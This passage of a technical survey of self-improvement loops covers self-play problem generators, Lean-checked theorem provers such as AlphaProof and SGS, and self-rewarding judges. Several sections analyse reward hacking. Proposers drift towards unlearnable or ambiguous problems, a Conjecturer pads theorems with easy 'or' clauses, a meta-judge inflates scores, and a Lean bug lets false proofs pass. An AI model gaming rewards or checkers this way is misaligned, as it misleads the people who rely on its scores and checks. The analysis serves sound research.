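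Other loops decline more slowly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero, a system that writes its own questions, for 15 rounds. Its accuracy peaked in round four and began to decline clearly in round nine. To forecast the decline, they trained a small language model on each round's data and measured how much harder the next round's data was for it to predict. By round three, one round before the peak, the new data was no harder to predict than the old, which suggests that the system was mostly reinforcing what it already did.

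### Game search as an outside teacher

One way around these limits is to take the training data from a system that doesn't depend on the language model. Molfetta and colleagues used fixed search programs for this and raised a small model's scores in both games and mathematics. They first trained MuZero-like players through self-play. A finished player then searched positions with 50 simulations each, and they stored the chosen move, the alternatives, the estimated values and the likely continuations for every position.

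A program replays these continuations under the rules of the game and discards any record it can't reproduce. It then turns the rest into text that compares the chosen move with an alternative and, where possible, includes the opponent's reply. The language model learns to write this comparison from only the board, the rules and the legal moves. It also answers simpler questions, such as which squares are occupied or what the board will look like after a move.

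One version of the training resembles DAgger. The language model writes a response, and a frozen copy that can see the search record shows how it would have continued at each word. The model being trained therefore gets guidance on its own mistakes, not just examples of good play.

The search player, as teacher, can supply moves that the language model would almost never find by sampling, so the model's own pass@k doesn't limit what it can learn. But the language model's progress doesn't improve the search player, whose self-play training finished before the language model's began.

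## Language models that write their own training problems

A model eventually learns all it can from a fixed list of questions. AlphaZero avoids this limit because its games against itself keep producing harder positions. Since 2025, researchers have tried to give language models the same advantage by training them to write their own problems as well as solve them.

### One model in two roles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to write small programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever one is missing. If the program returns x² + 1, the solver might get the program and the input 3 and have to predict the output, 10. Or it might get the program and the output 10 and have to find an input, where either 3 or −3 is correct. In the third kind of puzzle, it gets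 several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it wasn't given.

One training step goes like this:

1. The model looks at a few of its past puzzles and proposes a new program and input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output completes the puzzle.
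3. The model tries to solve the accepted puzzles, and Python checks its answers.
4. Both roles receive rewards, and one update changes the weights they share.

The solver gets 1 for a correct answer and a negative reward for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer's reward for a valid puzzle depends on *r*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

> proposer reward = 0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise

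If the solver attempts each puzzle eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle solved once and 0.125 for one solved seven times. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the solver can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, so "zero data" refers only to the additional training.

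The best 7-billion-weight version started from a model specialized in code. Its average over programming and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, against 48.6 for the best earlier model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated examples. Most of the gain was in mathematics, from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. Absolute Zero reached only 46.8, less than the earlier model, when it started from the same general-purpose model. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests similar to the training puzzles, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the two larger ones kept improving.

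Learning to propose seems to have contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Replacing the changing selection of past puzzles with a fixed prompt lowered it more, by about 3 points. But rewarding only the solver still changes the proposer, because the two roles share weights. A frozen-improver control would take its puzzles from an untouched copy of the original model.

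### Agreement instead of a checker

Most questions can't be checked by running a program, so R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a vote instead. As *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it, two copies of the same model become a challenger, which writes questions, and a solver, which answers them. The challenger trains while the solver is frozen, then the solver trains on the new questions while the challenger is frozen, and the cycle repeats.

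For each question, the solver writes several answers, and the system groups the ones that agree. If *s* is the share of answers in the largest group, the challenger's reward is

> min(s, 1 − s) − λ × (share of the batch made up of similarly worded questions)

The first term is highest when half of the answers agree. The second term, weighted by the constant λ, discourages the challenger from repeating the same question. The solver gets a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the most common answer and 0 for any other.

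The solver's own majority vote therefore decides which answers count as correct, so training can reinforce a mistake the solver makes often, as sharpening does. The challenger's reward makes this worse because it favours questions that split the solver's answers, and the vote is less reliable on those than on questions where nearly all the answers agree.

In tests by Li and colleagues, R-Zero raised a 4-billion-weight model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1, and an 8-billion-weight model's from 49.2 to 54.7. Absolute Zero, which practices on code instead of mathematics, raised the same models to 46.4 and 52.7. After about three rounds, however, models trained with R-Zero usually stopped improving or got worse.

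The 15-round run by Wang and colleagues shows what happens if the loop keeps going. They tested saved versions of the 4-billion-weight model on 500 problems, with eight attempts at each:

| Round | Correct on one attempt | Solved within eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

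Wang and colleagues say the decline began in round nine, but by round eight accuracy was already almost five points below its peak. The values in the last two columns fell too, so the solver also became a worse teacher.

### Hard problems that teach nothing

Both proposer rewards measure how often the solver succeeds or agrees with itself, not whether it learns anything. Suppose a program multiplies two long numbers, scrambles the digits in a way the model can't follow, and prints whether the result is odd or even. It passes all of Absolute Zero's checks because it runs and always gives the same output for the same input. The solver can only guess, so it is right about half the time and the proposer earns about 0.5.

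In R-Zero, an ambiguous question can have the same effect. A solver asked how many months have 28 days might answer "one" half the time and "twelve" the other half. The challenger then gets the highest possible first term in its reward, and which of the two answers wins the vote is more or less chance.

Problems that the solver can never learn can crowd out useful ones. When the solver masters a useful kind of problem, the proposer's reward for it falls towards zero. An unlearnable problem keeps its reward, so a proposer that follows only the reward tends to drift towards such problems. Theorem provers that write their own conjectures have a similar weakness. Self-guided self-play addresses it by adding a third role that scores how relevant each problem is.

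### Filtering problems or fixing the reward

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of problems that enter training matters more than how the system rewards the answers. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and one kind of Absolute Zero puzzle, in which the model predicts a Python program's output. When switched on, a filter admitted to training only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

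They also varied the information used to compute each reward. The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on how many of its 16 answers agreed. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a tiny language of 15 arithmetic and comparison operators, where every program outputs exactly one whole number. Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python test and 53% on the tiny-language test.

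| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

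The solver learned Python almost as well from rewards for agreement as from rewards for the true output when the filter was on, but every Python run collapsed without it. Runs that rewarded agreement settled on answers that were unanimous but wrong. Runs that rewarded the true output failed because the pool filled up with programs whose output changes each time they are executed, which left no stable answer to learn.

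The tiny language separates these two failures. Its programs can't be ambiguous, and a solver rewarded for true outputs in that language stayed near its starting level without any filter. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. This holds for Python, but the filter also relies on the interpreter. In all three successful runs, an outside check determined which problems were sound, even if it didn't grade the answers.

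They also report that, in the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, the system collapsed faster when the proposer had access to the true outputs. They call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, so the solver reaches a consensus sooner, and nothing ensures that the consensus is correct. The evidence is thin because it comes from comparing two runs. In the tiny language, however, the run with the better-informed proposer ended up at 38%, compared with 18% for the other.

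A filter that admits a few failing programs does damage that is easy to miss. When the system admitted 5% of the programs that failed the check, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the system admitted 20% of the failing programs, but fell to 0.4% when it admitted 40%. Even then, an average over a broader mix of tests looked normal.

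The loop can also run short of suitable problems, even with a perfect filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's puzzles entered the pool, mainly because their difficulty no longer suited the solver. The solver kept practising old puzzles for a while, then stopped improving. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

### Apparent variety

A valid problem with new wording can still be useless. For example, one question might be about a farm with 10 chickens and rabbits that have 28 legs in total, and another about a car park with 10 motorcycles and cars that have 28 wheels in total. Both reduce to x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28, but R-Zero's penalty compares only wording, so it treats them as different. It also compares questions only within the current batch, so the challenger can repeat last round's questions without penalty.

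Li and colleagues found that this happens in practice. During R-Zero's training, the penalty fell steadily, which suggested growing variety, but the underlying problems became more repetitive both within and between rounds. Their system, R-Diverse, uses a separate code model to translate each question into a program that solves it, and compares the programs. It penalizes questions that resemble any from earlier rounds, and fills 30% of the solver's training set with old problems so the solver doesn't forget them.

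With these changes, the 4-billion-weight model reached 50.7 on the mathematics benchmarks after three rounds and 52.6 after five. By then, R-Zero's performance had declined. The benefit came from a better problem source. But people designed the new penalty, and the code model that measures similarity doesn't improve with the loop.

Human examples can also widen the range of questions. Yu, Mou and colleagues asked models to write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each model produced (*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, 2026). The most varied model's score rose from 12.0 without examples to 29.1 when it could draw on an entire set of human-written questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adapts R-Zero to show the challenger a few human-written questions.

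### Measuring what is new in each round

Wang and colleagues forecast R-Zero's decline with a measure they call *learnable information gain*. For round *t*, with a small language model trained on the data from round *t* − 1, it is

> C(t) = average prediction loss on round t's data − average prediction loss on round t − 1's data

C is close to zero when the new data follows the same patterns as the old. The method gives more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers, and it stops training when C stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6 on the mathematics benchmarks, a point above R-Diverse. Stopping early contributed more to the benefit than the weighting did.

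Wang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in all six self-training methods they tested, including STaR and Absolute Zero. Applying the stopping rule to these methods raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than one percentage point below the result of picking the best round in hindsight.

C is useful as a signal to stop, but it would make a poor reward for a proposer. It measures how unfamiliar the data is, so a proposer could earn a high reward by writing random letters. Stopping also doesn't restart learning. To get further gains after the signal, Wang and colleagues added questions from outside the loop, which raised the average by another 2.1 points.

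### Starting from random weights

All these systems begin with a model trained on much of the internet, so it is hard to tell how much their problems teach the model and how much they only bring out abilities it already had. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two small networks together, both from random weights. One network, the generator, writes short programs, which a simple computer runs. The other, the learner, is trained to predict each byte of the output from the bytes before it.

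The simple computer is a *universal Turing machine*, which means that with enough time and memory it could run any computation. Its language has eight basic instructions, plus ten shortcuts for common combinations, and any string of them is a runnable program. The generator therefore can't write invalid code, but almost every program it could write is worthless.

At first, Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. They rejected this because a program can make any sequence harder by mixing in random bytes. The reward they chose instead compares two directions of change in the learner's weights: how they would have to move to predict the new sequence better, and how they have actually moved since the halfway point of training so far. Leaving out a rescaling taken from the optimizer, it is

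> reward = | (change that the sequence calls for) · (recent change in the weights) |

Suppose the learner had only two weights, and they had recently moved by (3, 0). A sequence that would move them by (2, 0) earns 6. One that the learner has already mastered would not move them and earns 0. Random bytes might move them by (0, 2), which also earns 0 because that change is unrelated to what the learner has been learning. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler method with pretrained models. It never trains the proposer, and uses the current solver's results to choose among the tasks the proposer suggests.

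Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music, DNA and computer code, none of which it had trained on. In each case, the loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power:

> loss = E + A · compute^(−α)

E is the loss that remains however much compute is used. For text, self-play had an exponent α of 0.123, so ten times the compute removes about a quarter of the loss above E. Published exponents for models trained directly on text are lower, between 0.048 and 0.099. Training on text is still the better way to learn English, because self-play has a higher E, since computation alone can't reveal the facts and vocabulary of a particular world.

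The absolute scores are still weak. With a million weights, the learner needed 5.34 bits to encode each byte of text, compared with 8 for random guessing. But it needed 7.75 bits when trained on random programs from the same language, and 5.96 when the rewards were shuffled among the programs, so the choice of programs mattered. By round 512, the generator had written programs that produce Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which appeared in 164 million random programs. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) had already shown that training on random computation can help with real data, but it didn't use a generator that learns.

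None of the networks had more than 25 million weights. People also contributed more than the title suggests. Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several, and they tuned settings such as the learning rate using text and DNA, although neither network trained on that data. A hand-designed source of artificial grammars did better than the generator on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

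### Which parts of the improver change

| Part | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Zero-data pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem source | Changes with the shared weights | Changes: the trained challenger | Changes: the trained generator |
| Teacher | Changes: samples from the current model | Changes: samples from the current solver | The machine that runs the programs, fixed |
| Judge | Python, fixed | Changes: a vote among the solver's answers | The bytes that the machine actually produces, fixed |
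| Learning rule | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The formula for rewarding the proposer is also fixed in all three. R-Zero has the most changing parts, including its judge, so it has no outside check on its mistakes. A loop can therefore change more of its improver than AlphaZero does and still end up with a worse improver.

Cowsik and colleagues also tested directly whether their generator improved over time. They saved versions of it and built several sets of programs, each drawn from 16 versions up to a cutoff point in training. They then trained a million-weight learner from scratch on the same amount of data from each set. The later the cutoff, the better the learner predicted text, audio and images it had never seen.

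This is close to a swap test of the problem source, since the learners had the same design and budget and only the programs differed. It is good evidence that the loop improved one part of its own improver. However, the test leaves out the computing power spent on training the generator. Each later set also covers a longer stretch of training, so some of its advantage may come from mixing more varied versions of the generator. Comparing a set written by a single early version with one written by a single late version would show how much.

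## Theorem provers that learn from a proof checker

Formal proofs can be checked automatically, much as the rules of chess determine who won a game. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs as computer code, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof and accepts or rejects the whole. Lean can check a proof without an answer key, even when nobody has proved the theorem before, and its rules stay the same throughout training.

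Writing a proof in Lean is also a lot like playing a game. At each point, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the available assumptions and the goals left to prove. A move is a *tactic*, a command that changes the state. For example, one tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. The proof is complete when no goals remain. But there is no opponent, and a search program can go back to any earlier state and try a different tactic.

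Unlike chess, mathematics has no standard starting position. A prover can't produce harder theorems just by playing against itself, so something else has to supply them. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but it doesn't check that the statement means what its author intended.

Lean can have bugs, too. The release notes in *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) describe one, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. A mathematician is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but a prover in training makes millions of attempts, and training reinforces whatever Lean accepts.

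### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's loop to Lean. A network with 3 billion weights reads the proof state, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses these outputs to look for a proof, and the network then trains on the proofs the search finds. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the search gives priority to the one that looks hardest, because all of them must be proved.

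The network starts with weights trained first on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean.

To create problems for AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues had a version of Google's Gemini model translate about 1 million questions from ordinary language into Lean. It made many translations of each, about 80 million statements in total. A wrong translation is still a definite mathematical statement, and AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can learn from many of the mistranslations. A scheduling program favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and it allows a longer search after each failure. These human-written rules serve the same purpose as an improving opponent does for AlphaZero.

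AlphaProof also helped improve the translator that supplied its problems. Hubert and colleagues had the translator work on questions for which they already had a correct Lean version, then used AlphaProof to try to prove that the two versions were equivalent. Translations that passed were added to the translator's training data. They did this outside the main training loop, and judged the translator by its accuracy, which reached 60% on 50 olympiad problems, rather than by how much a prover learned from its output.

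The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, and producing the problems took about 100,000. As training went on, the search needed far fewer simulations to solve a given share of problems. With 300 simulations, the final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Earlier networks couldn't match that even with vastly more search. With the same amount of search, the late teacher therefore finds proofs that the early one would miss. But like AlphaGo Zero's promotion test, this compares only the teachers, not their students.

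### Training on variants of one hard problem

If search fails on a problem, AlphaProof can train specifically for that problem. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. It can build more variants from promising ones, in up to 15 rounds. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the original problem together.

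Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Average compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

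The best earlier system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. But training on variants took 500 TPU-days for each of the 258 IMO problems, or about 129,000 TPU-days in total, more than AlphaProof's entire main training.

It is also hard to say how much of the gain comes from the variants, because the table doesn't include a search run with the same compute budget. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, search gained about 4 points on the IMO problems for every tenfold increase in compute. If that rate had continued, search would have reached about 56% at 500 TPU-days, close to the 58.3% from training on variants. Returns from search may well fall off before then, but checking would require a run at that budget.

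At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved. For each of the three, it trained on variants of the problem for two to three days. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, in the silver-medal range.

### Solver, Conjecturer and Guide

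The Gemini model that writes AlphaProof's variants doesn't learn which of them were useful. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) had already trained a model to write better theorems for a prover. Their conjecturer learns from whichever of its earlier statements the current prover could barely prove, and the prover learns by expert iteration. This pushes the conjecturer towards harder statements, but as in Absolute Zero and R-Zero, these aren't necessarily useful.

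Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to fix this with a system called SGS, for self-guided self-play. It aims to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, take different roles. The *Solver* writes proofs, the *Conjecturer* writes practice theorems, and the *Guide* scores the practice theorems. A round goes like this:

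1. For every target that the Solver has never solved, the Conjecturer writes one related but simpler theorem.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at each target and each practice theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The Solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out any theorem that it solved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The Conjecturer trains on a reward for each practice theorem.

That reward is

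> reward = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is close to Absolute Zero's proposer reward: 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if none do. It is also 0 if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the current batch. The Guide reads the practice theorem next to its target and gives three marks: relevance from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and 1 for redundant assumptions or 0 for none. Then

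> R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0. If the complexity mark is 3 or 4, R_guide is 0 whatever the other marks are. Some invented practice theorems show how the two factors work together:

| Practice theorem | Attempts that succeed | R_solve | R_guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly useful, with a simple conclusion | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
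| Equally useful, but among the easiest | 8 of 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Unrelated to the target, but tidy | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| Related, but with a tangled conclusion | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated theorem still receives more than half the reward of the useful one, so the formula penalizes untidiness more than irrelevance. The system rescales the rewards in each batch to range from 0 to 1 before training the Conjecturer.

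### How many targets SGS solved

Bailey and colleagues counted the targets that each method had solved at least once. They first compared three kinds of reinforcement learning without practice theorems and chose the best as their baseline. After 4 million generations (outputs written by the model), the baseline had solved 1,977 of the 3,323 targets, or 59.5%. SGS went on to solve almost 10% of the remaining 1,346 within 8 million generations.

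To estimate where each method would end up, they fitted this curve to its results:

> R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of targets solved after C generations, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. At C_mid generations the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how quickly it approaches A. If B is 1, for example, the curve is 91% of the way from R₀ to A after 10 × C_mid generations.

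SGS has a fitted ceiling of 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues report as 7% higher than the ceiling for reinforcement learning alone. SGS passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. Much of the 7% is still a projection, because SGS had solved at most about 4 percentage points more than the baseline by the end of the runs (10% of 1,346 targets is about 4% of the full set).

The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random halves of the data. The estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, so they treat smaller differences with caution. They also removed the last 30% of the run, which lowered the estimate by 1.6%. The estimate may therefore rise as the run gets longer, in which case 67.1% would be too low. Both tests use data from one run, so they don't measure how much a second run would differ.

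Some of the unsolved third may be impossible to prove, because a language model translated the targets into Lean and such translations are sometimes false. The researchers removed statements that another prover could disprove and those that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, but kept those GPT-5 mini was unsure about.

After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight model had solved more targets than the 671-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves in four attempts. By then the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at every target, so it isn't the better prover per attempt. The comparison with reinforcement learning is more informative, because both methods make eight attempts at every target in every round.

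### Freezing or removing parts of the problem source

Bailey and colleagues then reran the system with parts of the problem source frozen or removed, keeping the Solver's learning rule and the targets the same.

| Version | Conjecturer sees unsolved targets | Conjecturer trains | Guide | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most (ceiling 67.1%) |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fewer (ceiling 65.5%) |
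| Frozen Conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Fewer still, but more than reinforcement learning alone |
| No targets shown | No | Yes | No | No more than reinforcement learning alone |

The frozen Conjecturer is a frozen-improver control for the problem source. Its practice theorems helped at first, but the Solver soon mastered the kinds it could write. The number of theorems suitable for training kept falling, and the system gradually turned into ordinary reinforcement learning. The cleanest comparison is with the version that has no Guide, which differs only in that its Conjecturer trains. That Conjecturer helped the Solver reach more targets than the frozen one did, even though many of its theorems eventually became absurd.

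Some of that advantage may come from better formatting. The untrained Conjecturer writes its theorem in a usable format only 51.5% of the time, and training raises that share, while a frozen Conjecturer keeps wasting about half its outputs. But bad formatting can't explain why the supply of suitable theorems shrinks over time, since a frozen model's error rate should stay roughly the same. A control that froze the Conjecturer after teaching it the format would separate the effect of formatting from the rest of the advantage.

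The experiment also isn't a swap test, because a late Conjecturer's theorems suit the Solver it trained with and might be too hard for a fresh one.

Without the Guide, the Solver had far more solvable practice theorems but solved fewer targets. After about 4 million generations, the Conjecturer began to write long conclusions that joined several statements with "or". Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's.

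An invented example shows why such theorems earn a high reward: "for every whole number n, n² + n is even, or n is prime, or n³ ends in 7". Proving any one part is enough, and the first part is easy. The Solver may still fail often because it has to notice which part to prove, so the theorem counts as hard. Practice on theorems like this does little to help the Solver prove a target with a single, difficult conclusion. With the Guide, the Conjecturer still wrote relevant theorems late in the run. For one target about a triangle, it assumed a particular order for the side lengths, which a proof by cases needs.

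In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as a network with links between related ones. They prove that if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that follows links at random is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially, even if its rule for choosing the next theorem never improves. The number of theorems a system can prove is therefore a poor measure of its progress. Because real conjecturers drift towards artificially complex theorems, Chen and Li also propose a method that favours diversity.

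The Guide's measured benefit is fairly small. The two fitted ceilings differ by 1.6 points, not much more than the 1.1% uncertainty in the fit, although SGS was ahead at every point in training. The gap might have widened in a longer run, since the collapse began only halfway through.

Showing the Conjecturer the unsolved targets made a much larger difference. Without them, and with difficulty as its only reward, it wrote many hard theorems that were useless for the targets, and training it brought no benefit. Training helped only when the Conjecturer had a list of goals to work towards, which people supplied.

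A separate experiment changed the Solver's learning rule to CISPO, a relative of GRPO. The Solver soon became nearly deterministic, so its eight attempts at a theorem tended to all succeed or all fail. Both outcomes give the Conjecturer no reward, so it stopped learning, and SGS ended up no better than CISPO alone. The Conjecturer's ability to improve thus depends on the Solver's learning rule, which people choose.

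### The Guide stays fixed

Bailey and colleagues did not train the Guide during self-play. They fine-tuned it beforehand on 2,048 examples, but only so that it would write its marks in the right format. Its standards come from a prompt that the researchers, rather than the self-play loop, revised during a long test run. They read the Conjecturer's theorems, found flaws and told the Guide to mark down theorems that had them. They wrote the final prompt to penalize, among other things, conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses.

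Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide to fall short on the hardest targets, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the Solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on later results, for example by rewarding practice theorems whose targets the Solver soon solves. For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the Solver had trained on more and more of a target's practice theorems as it got closer to solving that target. This would happen if the practice helped, but a Solver that was improving for other reasons would also solve more of the practice theorems.

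*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the Guide's marks with a measurement of the Solver. Using the same 3,323 targets, it compares the direction in which a practice theorem would move the Solver's weights with the direction in which a verified proof of a target would move them. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The system recalculates the target's direction with the Solver's current weights, so the standard for a useful theorem changes as the Solver learns, although the formula stays the same. Because the method requires a proof for comparison, its Conjecturer works from targets the Solver has already solved, while the SGS Conjecturer works from unsolved ones.

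## Models that judge their own answers

Many requests to a language model, such as writing a cover letter or planning a research project, have no answer key, and no program can check the result. Training on them requires a judge that can read the answers and evaluate them. The judge is usually a separate model that learns from people's preferences and then stays fixed while the policy improves. Researchers have also tried making the policy its own judge, hoping that its judging would improve along with its answers.

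### One model answers and scores

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 good answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of scoring an answer, keeping only examples that agreed with human rankings. A round of the loop then goes like this:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request and scores every answer out of five, three times over.
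3. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a pair. If the scores are equal, the system discards the pair.
4. The model trains on the pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO).

For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, DPO reduces

> loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(w) / p_old(w)) − log(p(l) / p_old(l)) ] )

p is the probability the model gives to an answer, p_old is that probability before training, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The scores are used only to determine which answer ranked higher, so the size of the gap between them has no effect.

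On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of comparisons before the loop, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. It also became a slightly better judge. When choosing between two answers, it agreed with human rankings 78.7% of the time before the loop, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. The loop never trained it to judge, but scoring an answer is a form of following instructions, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that its judging improved because it got better at following instructions in general.

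Most of the improvement in judging came from the human-ranked scoring examples, though, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training then added only 3 points. It is also unclear how much the better judge helped, because the answers, the judge and the number of training pairs all changed between the two rounds. A control that kept the first judge for the second round would isolate the judge's effect.

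The win rates also need some caution, because the model's answers more than doubled in length and model judges tend to prefer long answers. The researchers also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 requests, so length probably doesn't fully explain the higher win rates. But the model gained little in mathematics and logic, and its accuracy on the GSM8K school problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% during the loop.

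### A judge for the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains a model's judging directly. A single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers requests, scores each answer 11 times, and acts as a *meta-judge* that compares two of its own judgments of the same answer. The system picks the answer whose scores vary most and has the meta-judge compare its judgments in pairs. It then trains the model to prefer the judgment that wins most often over the one that loses most often.

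The researchers ran four rounds and trained the model's judging in only the first two. They compared the results with a self-rewarding loop that never trained judging. The win rates below are again against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length. Agreement is measured against human rankings of human-written answers.

| Version | Win rate, judging untrained | Win rate, judging trained | Agreement, judging untrained | Agreement, judging trained |
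|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The win rate rose by 14 points, while the judge's agreement with people peaked in round two and then fell back to its starting level. The paper suggests that agreement fell because the model's answers had drifted away from the human ones in this test. On answers from the original Llama model, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the judge from the loop without judge training. With only 170 pairs, that difference could easily be noise. So a model can get much better at answering while barely improving as a judge.

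The meta-judge also got worse. At first it preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training it did so 98% of the time, regardless of which judgment was better. The judge learned to give the higher scores that the meta-judge preferred, and over two rounds its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When nearly every answer scores close to 5, the scores are little help in telling which answer is better. Adding a meta-judge doesn't remove the need for an outside check, because nothing in the loop checks the meta-judge.

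### When scores rise and accuracy doesn't

A judge that changes with the policy can make a loop improve or deteriorate faster. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified loop in which the reward for an answer is the log of its probability under the current model. The sharpening that Huang and colleagues studied is similar, but its reward came from the original model and never changed.

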